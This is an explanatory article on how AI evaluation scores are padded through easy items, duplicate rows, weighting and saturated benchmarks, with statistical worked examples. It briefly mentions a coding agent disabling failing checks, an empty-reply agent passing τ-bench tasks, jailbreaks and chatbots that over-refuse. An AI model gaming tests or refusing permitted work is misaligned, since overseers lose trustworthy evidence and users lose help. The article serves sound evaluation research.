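# Padded AI evaluation scores: easy items, duplicate rows and averages that hide a critical failure

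## What goes into an evaluation score, and what counts as padding it?

An evaluation score summarizes how an artificial intelligence (AI) system did on a set of tests. Developers test chatbots, coding agents and other systems before release and again after changes, and the score is usually the percentage of tests the system passed. That percentage depends on the tests as well as on the system. Padding a score means raising it without changing the system, by adding tests that nearly every system passes or by counting the same pass several times. Because the score is an average, a large number of passes can also hide a single failure that should rule out approval.

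### From rows to a score

Teams use different words for the parts of a test. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a single test with defined inputs and success criteria a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls the single test a "test item" but also uses "trial" for each attempt.

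An item, which engineers often call a fixture, is one fixed test input with its expected result or grading rule. A row is the recorded result of running one item once on one system. A grader decides whether the row passes. It may be a program that runs unit tests, a language model working from a rubric, or a person. Items, graders and scoring rules make up the evaluation suite. A benchmark is a suite that many researchers share to compare models.

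The simplest score is the pass rate, the number of passing rows divided by the total number of rows. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the pass rate is the average of the rows. Most people in safety testing use it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 used a proportion of this kind as their main or only measure.

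Rows and items are easy to confuse when a system attempts each item more than once. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a document-reasoning benchmark called GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks. Each model attempts every task five times, producing 500 rows, and the graders check the answers against 1,275 criteria. A press release could give any of those three numbers as the size of the test, but only 100 of the rows are different tasks.

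Suppose a company tests a customer-service agent on 40 distinct items, running each once. The agent passes 30 and fails 10, so its score is 30/40, or 75%. One of the failures is on a critical item, meaning a single item whose failure should block approval whatever the other results are. This one checks whether the agent refuses to give one customer's home address to another. Every item, including the critical one, is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the score would still be 75% if the agent had protected the address and instead failed an item that tests its greeting.

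### Every average is a choice of weights

A plain average looks neutral because it treats all items alike. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, show what it commits the evaluator to. They write the score of a benchmark with n items as

S = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n

where zᵢ is the difficulty of item i on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(z) is the model's expected result on items of that difficulty. Each item has weight 1/n. If 60% of the items sit at the easy end of the scale, then the easy end has 60% of the weight, whether or not anybody decided that it should.

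Whether that is too much depends on what the score is for. Sun and colleagues measure how far a benchmark's spread of difficulty is from a target spread, and they use an even spread where nobody has stated a target. Compared with an even spread, 10 of 25 popular benchmarks are off by at least a tenth of the full difficulty range, averaged over their items. Sun and colleagues stress that the even spread is a default for evaluators with no prior information about which difficulties matter. The ten benchmarks are therefore not necessarily faulty, and a suite built for one product may have good reason to be uneven.

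Many suites sort their items into categories, which gives two ways to average the results. Suppose the 40 items are 32 routine requests, of which the agent passes 28, and 8 privacy items, of which it passes 2.

| Category | Items | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 32 | 28 | 87.5% |
| Privacy | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Average over all items | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Average of the two category rates | | | 56.25% |

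Both scores use the same rows but weight them differently. The micro-average is taken over all items, so a privacy item weighs as much as a routine one. The macro-average is the average of the category averages, so each category has half the weight, and a privacy item counts for 6.25 points and a routine one for about 1.6. Which average is right depends on the company. The micro-average suits one that expects four routine requests for every privacy question and considers all failures equally serious, while the macro-average suits one that cares about the two areas equally.

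Whether a score gives equal weight to every item or to every subject can depend on one line in a settings file. *Groups & Benchmarks*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness, explains that the program averages over all items by default, so a subject with 200 questions counts for more than one with 50. Changing one setting gives every subject equal weight. The documentation uses the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This kind of choice has confused people working with MMLU. In a 2023 forum thread, *MMLU reproducibility issue*, a user could not reproduce a published MMLU figure by averaging the subject scores, and a maintainer of the leaderboard replied that the displayed score was the average of the subject scores.

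Leaving a category out of a score amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, note that two leaderboards built on the same testing framework often show different MMLU scores because one counts all 57 subjects and the other counts five.

Composite indexes average whole benchmarks, which adds another layer of weights. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to 40 physics questions from a benchmark called CritPt and another 10% to a model's accuracy on 3,000 knowledge questions, so one physics question moves the index as much as 75 knowledge questions.

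The mix of subjects in an evaluation can decide which of two systems scores higher when they have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 models across subject areas, and in 29.5% of the pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

### What counts as padding

Padding means raising a score, deliberately or by accident, by changing which items or rows count while the tested system stays the same. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A padded score can be correct as benchmark accuracy but mislead a reader who takes it for generalized accuracy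 or compares it with last month's score from a less padded suite.

Padding can enter at the level of rows. An evaluator reruns ten of the agent's 30 passed items, perhaps after a crash, and both sets of results stay in the log. The pass rate is now 40 out of 50, or 80%. (Running every item equally often, as Artificial Analysis does with GDP.pdf, leaves each item's share of the weight alone.)

Ten new items that the agent passes have the same effect on the score as those ten repeated rows, though new items may test something new. A near-duplicate is worded differently from an existing item but tests the same thing, so results on the two nearly always agree. It raises the item count, but it affects the average as a copied row would.

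A single item can be padded through its rubric. Suppose a refund task gives credit for each criterion met, and an agent meets two of four, for 50%. Adding two criteria it is bound to meet, such as greeting the customer and writing in full sentences, raises its score to four of six, or 67%. The effect depends on the grading rule. Anthropic describes some rules that require combined grader scores to reach a threshold and others that require every grader to pass. When every grader must pass, extra easy criteria can't help an agent. AutomationBench-AA, an office-automation benchmark in the same composite index, guards against this padding by separating objectives, which the agent has to make true, from guardrails, which are true at the start and which the agent must not break. Only objectives earn credit, and breaking any guardrail reduces the task's score to zero. If guardrails also earned credit,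 an agent that did nothing would receive some.

The largest unit in a composite score is the individual benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model of ability to the average scores of many benchmarks, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without changing any questions. A system that does well on that benchmark would gain from the split.

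Removing hard items has the same effect as adding easy ones, and it takes less work. Deleting five of the agent's ten failed items raises its score from 75% (30/40) to about 86% (30/35). Reaching 86% by adding items would take 30 extra passes. Deletion is sometimes justified, because some items are broken. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task in many trials, the task is usually at fault. But in *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine images and text, twelve models all failed 695 of the 23,250 items, and manual checks confirmed defects in only 27.8% of the 695. The two don't directly contradict each other, since Anthropic's advice is about repeated trials by agents. Still, an evaluator who deleted every universally failed item in that collection would mostly be discarding items with no confirmed fault.

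Some changes to a suite lower scores, so they aren't padding. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index in October, it dropped 30 of the 70 CritPt questions because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that scores 72% on the remaining 40 and always solves the 30 dropped questions would have scored 84% on the full set. The new mix of benchmarks also widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters are, or will be, free to download) from 3 points to 12.

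### Other ways to inflate a score, and the two meanings of "safety case"

Several other practices inflate scores in different ways. Training on test data changes the system, so that it does better on those questions than it would on unseen ones. Tampering with a grader changes what counts as a pass. For example, a coding agent may disable the failing checks that its work was supposed to satisfy, which is one of the loopholes on NAAIMES's list. Reporting only the best of many runs selects a lucky result without changing the system or the suite.

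In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Software engineers call a single test a "test case", so "safety case" can sound like one test about safety. Below, "safety case" always means the whole argument, and a single test about safety is called an item. The distinction matters for padding because a hundred extra safety items may raise a pass rate without adding a step to the argument.

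### Why scores are worth padding, and how it happens by accident

People act on evaluation scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of new AI tools. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Rankings can also redirect research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits one neural network's 2012 win on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark with setting off the deep-learning boom.

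Regulators have begun to rely on scores too. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a significant role in showing that high-risk systems meet the accuracy and robustness requirements of the EU's AI Act, and a fundamental role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. A model that looks very capable attracts more obligations under the systemic-risk rules, so its developer may well have an incentive to score lower there, and might prefer a test suite full of items the model fails.

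A padded suite is weak evidence that anyone meant to pad it, since padding can happen innocently, for example when evaluators build items from templates. Yu and colleagues mention bias tests built from demographic templates. Filling a single sentence pattern with fifty group names produces fifty items, but a model may pass or fail them all together.

Good engineering practice can also pad a score. Anthropic advises teams to turn failures that users report into test items, and to let tasks that the agent has mastered "graduate" into a regression suite, which a team reruns to check that nothing has broken and which should have a pass rate near 100%. This suite is useful when it is kept separate from the harder tests. If a team pools the two and reports one pass rate, the score rises with each bug the team fixes and adds as a test, partly because the agent has improved and partly because the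 test set contains more items that the agent is almost certain to pass.

Items also become easy as models improve. In the *MMGist* study, 49.7% of the items had an average accuracy above 90% across the twelve models. This isn't padding in itself, but anyone who builds a new suite from old benchmarks inherits those items. Replacing them is slow. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write and check easy or middling questions, while hard ones need writers who work near the limit of human ability in their field. A team that has to double its suite quickly will therefore write mostly easy items.

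## How do easy items raise a score?

Every item that a system passes adds one to its passes and one to the total, while the number of failures stays where it was. As easy items accumulate, the same failures become a smaller share of the whole. If a system passes p of n items and an evaluator adds k more that it also passes, its score becomes

(p + k) / (n + k)

Setting this equal to a target score t gives p + k = tn + tk. Solving for k gives the number of easy items it takes to get there:

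k = (tn − p) / (1 − t)

The formula works for any target between the current score and 100%, and a fractional answer rounds up. For the customer-service agent that passes 30 of 40 items, it gives these results:

| Target score | Easy items to add | Passes / items | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40 / 50 | 10 |
| 90% | 60 | 90 / 100 | 10 |
| 95% | 160 | 190 / 200 | 10 |
| 99% | 960 | 990 / 1,000 | 10 |

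The agent fails the same ten items throughout, including the one about the customer's home address, so halving its failure rate always means doubling the suite. The last few points of the score therefore require the most added items. Adding them may still take little work, since a team can produce hundreds of items from one template.

Any batch of items on which the system does better than its current score will raise that score, even if the items aren't trivial. If the system passes a fraction q of the new items, the formula becomes k = (tn − p) / (q − t). If the agent passes 98% of the new items, adding about 75 of them raises its score to 90% and adding about 267 raises it to 95%, but no number of them will raise it to 99%.

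### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives a more exact meaning to "easy". In its two-parameter version, the probability that a system passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability passes that point. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fit this model to results from as many as 2,211 language models. They write the exponent with aθ + b, which makes their b a measure of easiness, and the difficulty in the formula above equals their −b/a.

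Take two systems with abilities 0 and 1 and give them four different items.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Ability 0 passes | Ability 1 passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Well matched, sharp | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Well matched, blunt | 0.5 | 0.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5 points |
| Very easy | −4 | 1 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1 point |

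The very easy item hardly distinguishes the two systems, even though it has the same discrimination as the first item. An item's information, which is a²P(1 − P) in this model, measures how much the item helps to estimate a system's ability. For a system of ability 0, an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 has information 0.25, while the very easy item has about 0.018. It would take about 14 of the very easy items to provide as much information about this system's ability as one item of difficulty 0.

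In the extreme case, every tested system passes an item. The results then can't determine the item's difficulty, because a lower difficulty always fits them slightly better. Qu and colleagues name near-constant results as one cause of instability in older fitting methods. One older program, mirt, failed to produce an answer on four of the six large benchmarks they tried. But how easy an item is depends on which systems are tested, so an item that all of today's leading models pass might still separate a small, cheap model from the rest.

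### Which comparisons survive

Suppose a second agent passes 24 of the original 40 items, or 60%, so the first agent leads by 15 percentage points. If the evaluator adds 60 items that both agents pass, the scores become 90% and 84%. With 160 such items, they become 95% and 92%. The first agent stays ahead because both agents gain the same number of passes and have the same total, but its lead shrinks from 15 points to 3. The second agent still fails 1.6 times as often as the first (16 items against 10), which a reader can see from the failure counts.

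An absolute threshold offers less protection. If the company approves any agent that scores at least 90%, the first agent qualifies once 60 easy items are added and the second once 120 are added, even though neither has improved.

Adding items that only some systems find easy can reverse a ranking. The first agent led by six passes on the original 40 items. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 requests in Spanish, and the second agent passes all 20 while the first passes 12. The first agent now has 42 passes out of 60 (70%) and the second has 44 (73%). This may be a fair result if the company has Spanish-speaking customers, but it depends on the choice of items as much as on the agents.

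Under a macro-average, which gives each category equal weight, items that every agent passes can still change the ranking. The first agent passed 28 of 32 routine requests and 2 of 8 privacy items, for a macro-average of 56.3%. If the second agent's 24 passes are 21 routine requests and 3 privacy items, its macro-average is 51.6%. Adding 32 routine requests that both agents pass raises the first agent to 59.4% and the second to 60.2%, which puts the second agent ahead. The new items halve the first agent's lead on routine requests, from about 22 points to 11, but do not change the second agent's 12.5-point lead on privacy.

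### Rankings or absolute scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks that rankings have generally deserved more trust than absolute scores. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he writes that models' accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that their rankings often do. Popular image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

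Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a related experiment in which models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on a fresh ImageNet test set, while their order hardly changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can be a good compass for people trying to improve models without being a certificate that a model is ready for use. Easy items that all systems pass mostly make a benchmark less reliable as a certificate. A company deciding whether to release its only agent has no other agents to rank it against, so it has to ask whether a score of 90% really shows that the agent is ready.

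Hardt doesn't have the same confidence in rankings from current multi-task benchmarks for language models. The models have seen different amounts of test-like material in training, which skews comparisons between them. A combined ranking can also change for irrelevant reasons. For instance, adding weak models to some popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the models at the top.

A stable ranking also doesn't help someone who needs to know the distances between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI of a given quality is falling, and finds a decline of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly 52%. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination (test questions that may have leaked into training data) barely affected the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it changed the price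 estimate by 0.49 log points a year, because the estimated distances between models had changed. This example concerns contamination, but padding can also change the distances between models while keeping their order.

### The agent that did nothing

Some items are easy because of how the evaluator grades them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found an example in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work such as changing airline bookings. Its designers deliberately made some tasks impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should decline these requests, so the grader checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. The empty-reply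 agent scored 38% on the airline section, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 35%.

The GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible tasks, since passing all of them would have given it at least 38%. An agent that is too eager to help can fail these tasks by making a change it should have refused, and it is sensible to test for that in customer service. The problem is that the grading rule gives a reasoned refusal and silence the same score.

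An evaluator can catch this by running a do-nothing baseline, a program that returns empty answers, and publishing its score alongside the agents' scores. This baseline scores 38% on the airline tasks, so an agent that scores 69% is only halfway between doing nothing and a perfect result.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers task validity, which means an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. The second covers outcome validity, which means a passing grade shows that the agent did the task. The third covers reporting, including comparisons with suitable baselines. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity and outcome validity in seven each, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

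Several of these problems made hard items easy. KernelBench tests code that agents write for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in those inputs, never their shape or layout in memory. Code that would have failed on other layouts passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites, gave credit for one kind of attack whenever the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if it had not run. This overstated performance by 32.5%.

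Faulty items can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser problems, and one leading agent's score on that section was 28 points too low.

### Saturated benchmarks

As models improve, whole benchmarks can become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. They gathered leaderboard results for 60 text benchmarks and calculated a saturation index for each:

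index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. If the gap is small compared with SE, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

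The "nearly half" result is less firm than it sounds because it depends on how the index is defined. The index measures only how close the top scores are, so a benchmark on which five models all score about 30% can be rated highly saturated even though its items are hard. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues also replaced the number of items in the standard error formula with its square root. For a 400-item benchmark with top scores of 92% and 90%, their formula gives an index of 0.95, and the usual one gives 0.38. When they applied the usual formula to all their benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

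Older benchmarks were saturated more often (54.5% of those over five years old, against 42.9% of those from the past two years), though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Besides age, the clearest pattern was that benchmarks with more items were less saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues suggest larger test sets as one remedy, along with harder items. Adding items helps only if the leading models score differently on them. A thousand extra questions that all five models answer correctly would bring their scores closer together without helping to show which is best.

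Akhtar and colleagues also want benchmark designers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. Some evaluators do retire tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 as legacy evaluations. Developers have used all three to advertise their models.

### Safety tests near the ceiling

Tests of whether a chatbot refuses plainly harmful requests are among the easiest for current models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page describes a set of 100 blunt requests involving self-harm, violence, illegal activity and other severe harms. The page gives results for 81 systems and marks the set as saturated.

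Models also score close to the maximum on developers' own suites. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card (test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that break the rules, 1.4 percentage points below the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That small difference in score means the newer model failed nearly three times as often, at about 2.2% against 0.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test categories since earlier cards, adding one for controlled substances, splitting another and merging two, so scores from different cards may come from different suites.

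Harder tests show differences between models that easy items shrink. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes a standard set of disallowed requests and a harder "challenge" set, which the company created to measure further progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports how often models refused jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that asked for help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI had pooled 100 such prompts with 900 blunt requests that both models refused, Astra would have scored 99.2% and Sol 95.9%, reducing the gap from 32.5 points to about 3.

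Even a perfect score on a hard set is limited evidence of reliability. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### When easy items belong in a suite

A regression suite is deliberately easy. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, so a single failure is worth investigating. Akhtar and colleagues say that if a benchmark is valid and covers a clearly defined ability, saturation may mean that models have mastered it. Nearly saturated tests can also detect a decline. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, a change the company might have missed if it had dropped its easy safety tests.

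Pooling regression tests with harder items can hide the failures those tests are meant to catch. Suppose the 60 easy items added to the agent's suite are regression tests, and the team reports a single score of 90% for all 100 items. If an update breaks one regression item and fixes one of the ten old failures, the pooled score stays at 90%. Separate scores would show the original 40 items rising from 75% to 77.5% and the regression suite falling from 100% to 98.3%, so the team would know to look for the broken item.

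Harmless requests are the other kind of easy item that evaluators need. A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, much as the silent agent did on τ-bench's impossible tasks. To detect this, evaluators add harmless requests, often on sensitive subjects, and measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of them that the chatbot refuses. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic separately reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

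A combined score would depend mainly on the mix of harmless and harmful requests. In a suite of 90 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, a chatbot that complies with everything scores 90%. If the proportions were reversed, a chatbot that refuses everything would score 90%. Neither is fit for release, and scoring the two types of request separately would show that each chatbot gets 0% on one of them.

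Easy items belong in the main score when that score estimates how often the system succeeds in everyday use. If 60% of a company's customers ask simple questions, simple questions should make up about 60% of the test. The company should take that share from its usage records and set it before seeing any results.

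## What do repeated rows do to a score and its margin of error?

Duplicating a passing row raises the pass rate, just as adding an easy item does. The duplicate also makes the score look more precise than it is, because the usual margin-of-error formula treats every row as independent.

If item i appears cᵢ times in the log and its result is sᵢ (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), the pass rate is

(c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

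An item that appears four times therefore has four times the weight of an item that appears once. Suppose the customer-service agent's log has three extra copies of each of its 30 passing rows. It now has 120 passes and 10 failures, and the score rises from 75% to 92.3%. Each passed item counts for about 3.1 percentage points, and each failed item, including the one about the home address, counts for about 0.8.

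The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew different items of the same kind. For a pass rate p over n independent rows, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true rate in 95% of such tests.

| Log | Passes / rows | Score | Naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item once | 30 / 40 | 75% | 6.8 points |
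| Three extra copies of each passing row | 120 / 130 | 92.3% | 2.3 points |
| Three extra copies of every row | 120 / 160 | 75% | 3.4 points |

The second and third logs give the evaluator no new information about the agent, yet the interval for the second log runs from 87.7% to 96.9%, which excludes the original score. Copying every row equally doesn't change the score but halves the standard error, so the score looks more precise than it is.

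### KDD Cup 99

For about a decade, duplicate rows distorted results on KDD Cup 99, one of the most widely used tests in computer security. The dataset contains network connections, each with 41 measured features and a label that marks it as normal or as a particular attack. The connections come from simulated traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA used in a 1998 evaluation. Researchers used the dataset to test programs that learn to detect intrusions. Many reported detection rates of 98% with 1% false alarms, but few commercial products used programs of this kind.

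Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009) that three quarters of the test records were copies of other records.

| Test records | Original | Distinct | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Normal traffic | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |
| Total | 311,027 | 77,289 | 75.2% |

Attacks make up 81% of the original test records but only 38% of the distinct ones. Most of the copies came from flooding attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic and produce huge numbers of matching connections. Two of these, smurf and neptune, account for over 71% of the test set, and other tools can easily spot them from the volume of traffic alone. More harmful attacks, such as an intruder with an ordinary account taking full control of a machine or an outsider breaking in over the network, are rare in the data. An outsider's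 break-in may take a single connection, so a program could miss such attacks with almost no loss in overall accuracy.

Tavallaee and colleagues also measured how easy the records were. They trained 21 classifiers, using seven standard learning methods on three random samples of the training data each, and all 21 correctly labelled the same 86.64% of the test records. Another standard method would probably score between 86% and 100%, whatever its merits.

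Duplicate records explain only a little of this. All 21 classifiers were still right on 83.41% of the distinct records, so the test set had too many easy items as well as duplicates. The replacement dataset, NSL-KDD, addresses both problems by including only one copy of each record in its test set and keeping a larger fraction of the hard records. It keeps 585 of the 589 records that at most five classifiers got right, but only 10,694 of the 64,468 that all 21 got right.

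Copies can also lower a score. In a second experiment with different training data, one of the seven methods, a support vector machine, scored only 65.01% on the original test set. It mislabelled one of the most frequent records, and every copy counted as another error. On the NSL-KDD test set, where that record appears once, the support vector machine was the only method whose accuracy rose, even though that set has a larger share of hard records.

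A score that estimates the share of connections a program labels correctly should arguably count every copy, because a network under a flooding attack does receive vast numbers of matching connections. But KDD Cup 99 is a weak basis for that estimate, because its traffic is synthetic and an earlier critic found that it didn't resemble the workload of real networks. A security team also probably cares less about one more connection in a flood than about an intruder taking over a server.

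### Near-duplicates, templates and translations

Exact copies are the simplest kind of repeated row. More often, a team fills one template with many names, translates a question into several languages, or asks several questions about one passage. Each group of related questions is a cluster, and results within a cluster tend to agree.

The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 if two items from the same cluster agree no more often than two unrelated items, and 1 if they always agree. In a cluster of m items, each item brings its own variance plus a share r of that variance for each of its m − 1 partners. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) by the design effect:

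design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give as much information. Suppose a team makes 500 items by filling each of ten templates with 50 group names, and a model passes 90% of them.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
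| 0 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 85 | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 9.5 points |

Adding more names to each template would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed b/r, where b is the number of clusters and r is the correlation within them. Ten templates with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth at most 20 independent items. Ten more templates would double that limit. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one.

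Real clusters differ in size, and large ones widen the margin of error more because they contain many more pairs of items. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the classical adjustment, which replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of items.

The adjustment matters for *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities. Its set of 200 harm queries contains 38 that closely repeat the wording of others, leaving 162 distinct ones. *FUSE* concludes that an interval treating all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. That factor would be right if the evaluator dropped the 38 repeats. If all 200 stay in the average, the sizes of the groups also matter, and the largest three have 12, 9 and 7 queries. The squared sizes of all the groups add up to 486, so the adjusted m is 2.43. If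 queries in the same group always agreed, the effective sample size would be about 82, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The factor of 1.11 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between queries in the same group.

*FUSE* also says that duplication doesn't shift its averages in expectation, which is true if models respond to the repeated queries much as they do to the rest. All the repeats come from a set of questions about laboratory protocols, which supplies 33% of the queries but 17% of the distinct ones. Removing the repeats would therefore change the average for a model that responds differently to protocol questions than to the others.

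The value of r depends on the results and on what the evaluator wants to estimate, so similar wording is only a rough guide to it. Noonan took about 1,000 rows from whole documents and asked how precisely they could locate a cutoff in a set of scores. They gave the same precision as about 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. The second figure was higher because, after allowing for chance, rows from the same document were less likely to fall on the same side of the higher cutoff. Two systems tested on the same items can also have different effective sample sizes, if one fails whole templates and the other fails scattered items.

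### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator who knows which items belong together doesn't have to estimate r separately. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula from the social sciences that works directly on the results:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum is over every ordered pair of different rows i and j in the same cluster. When two rows in a pair are both above average or both below, the product of their differences from the average is positive, which increases the clustered standard error. In the log with four copies of every row, each row has three identical partners, which add three times the original variance. This makes the variance four times as large, so the standard error doubles from 3.4 points to 6.8, the same as with 40 distinct items.

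Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each of many passages, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Effective sample size |
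|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. In MGSM, translated questions add some information that exact copies would not. If a model's answers to a problem always agreed across languages, the 2,500 questions would give a score only as precise as 250 independent questions would. The actual score is as precise as one from nearly 750.

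Repeated runs of one item form a cluster too. Miller advises averaging each item's runs, then computing the standard error from those averages, since pooling all the answers would treat them as separate questions. The extra runs still reduce the effect of chance in the model's answers. If a model's chances of passing the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each item twice cuts the score's variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of items remains. On the same assumption, the 500 rows of GDP.pdf would give about the same precision as 214 tasks with one attempt each.

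### The objection about small suites

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals are unreliable when a suite is small. Both the ordinary and the clustered intervals depend on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. If an agent passes all 40 items, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 40 passes don't rule out a future failure.

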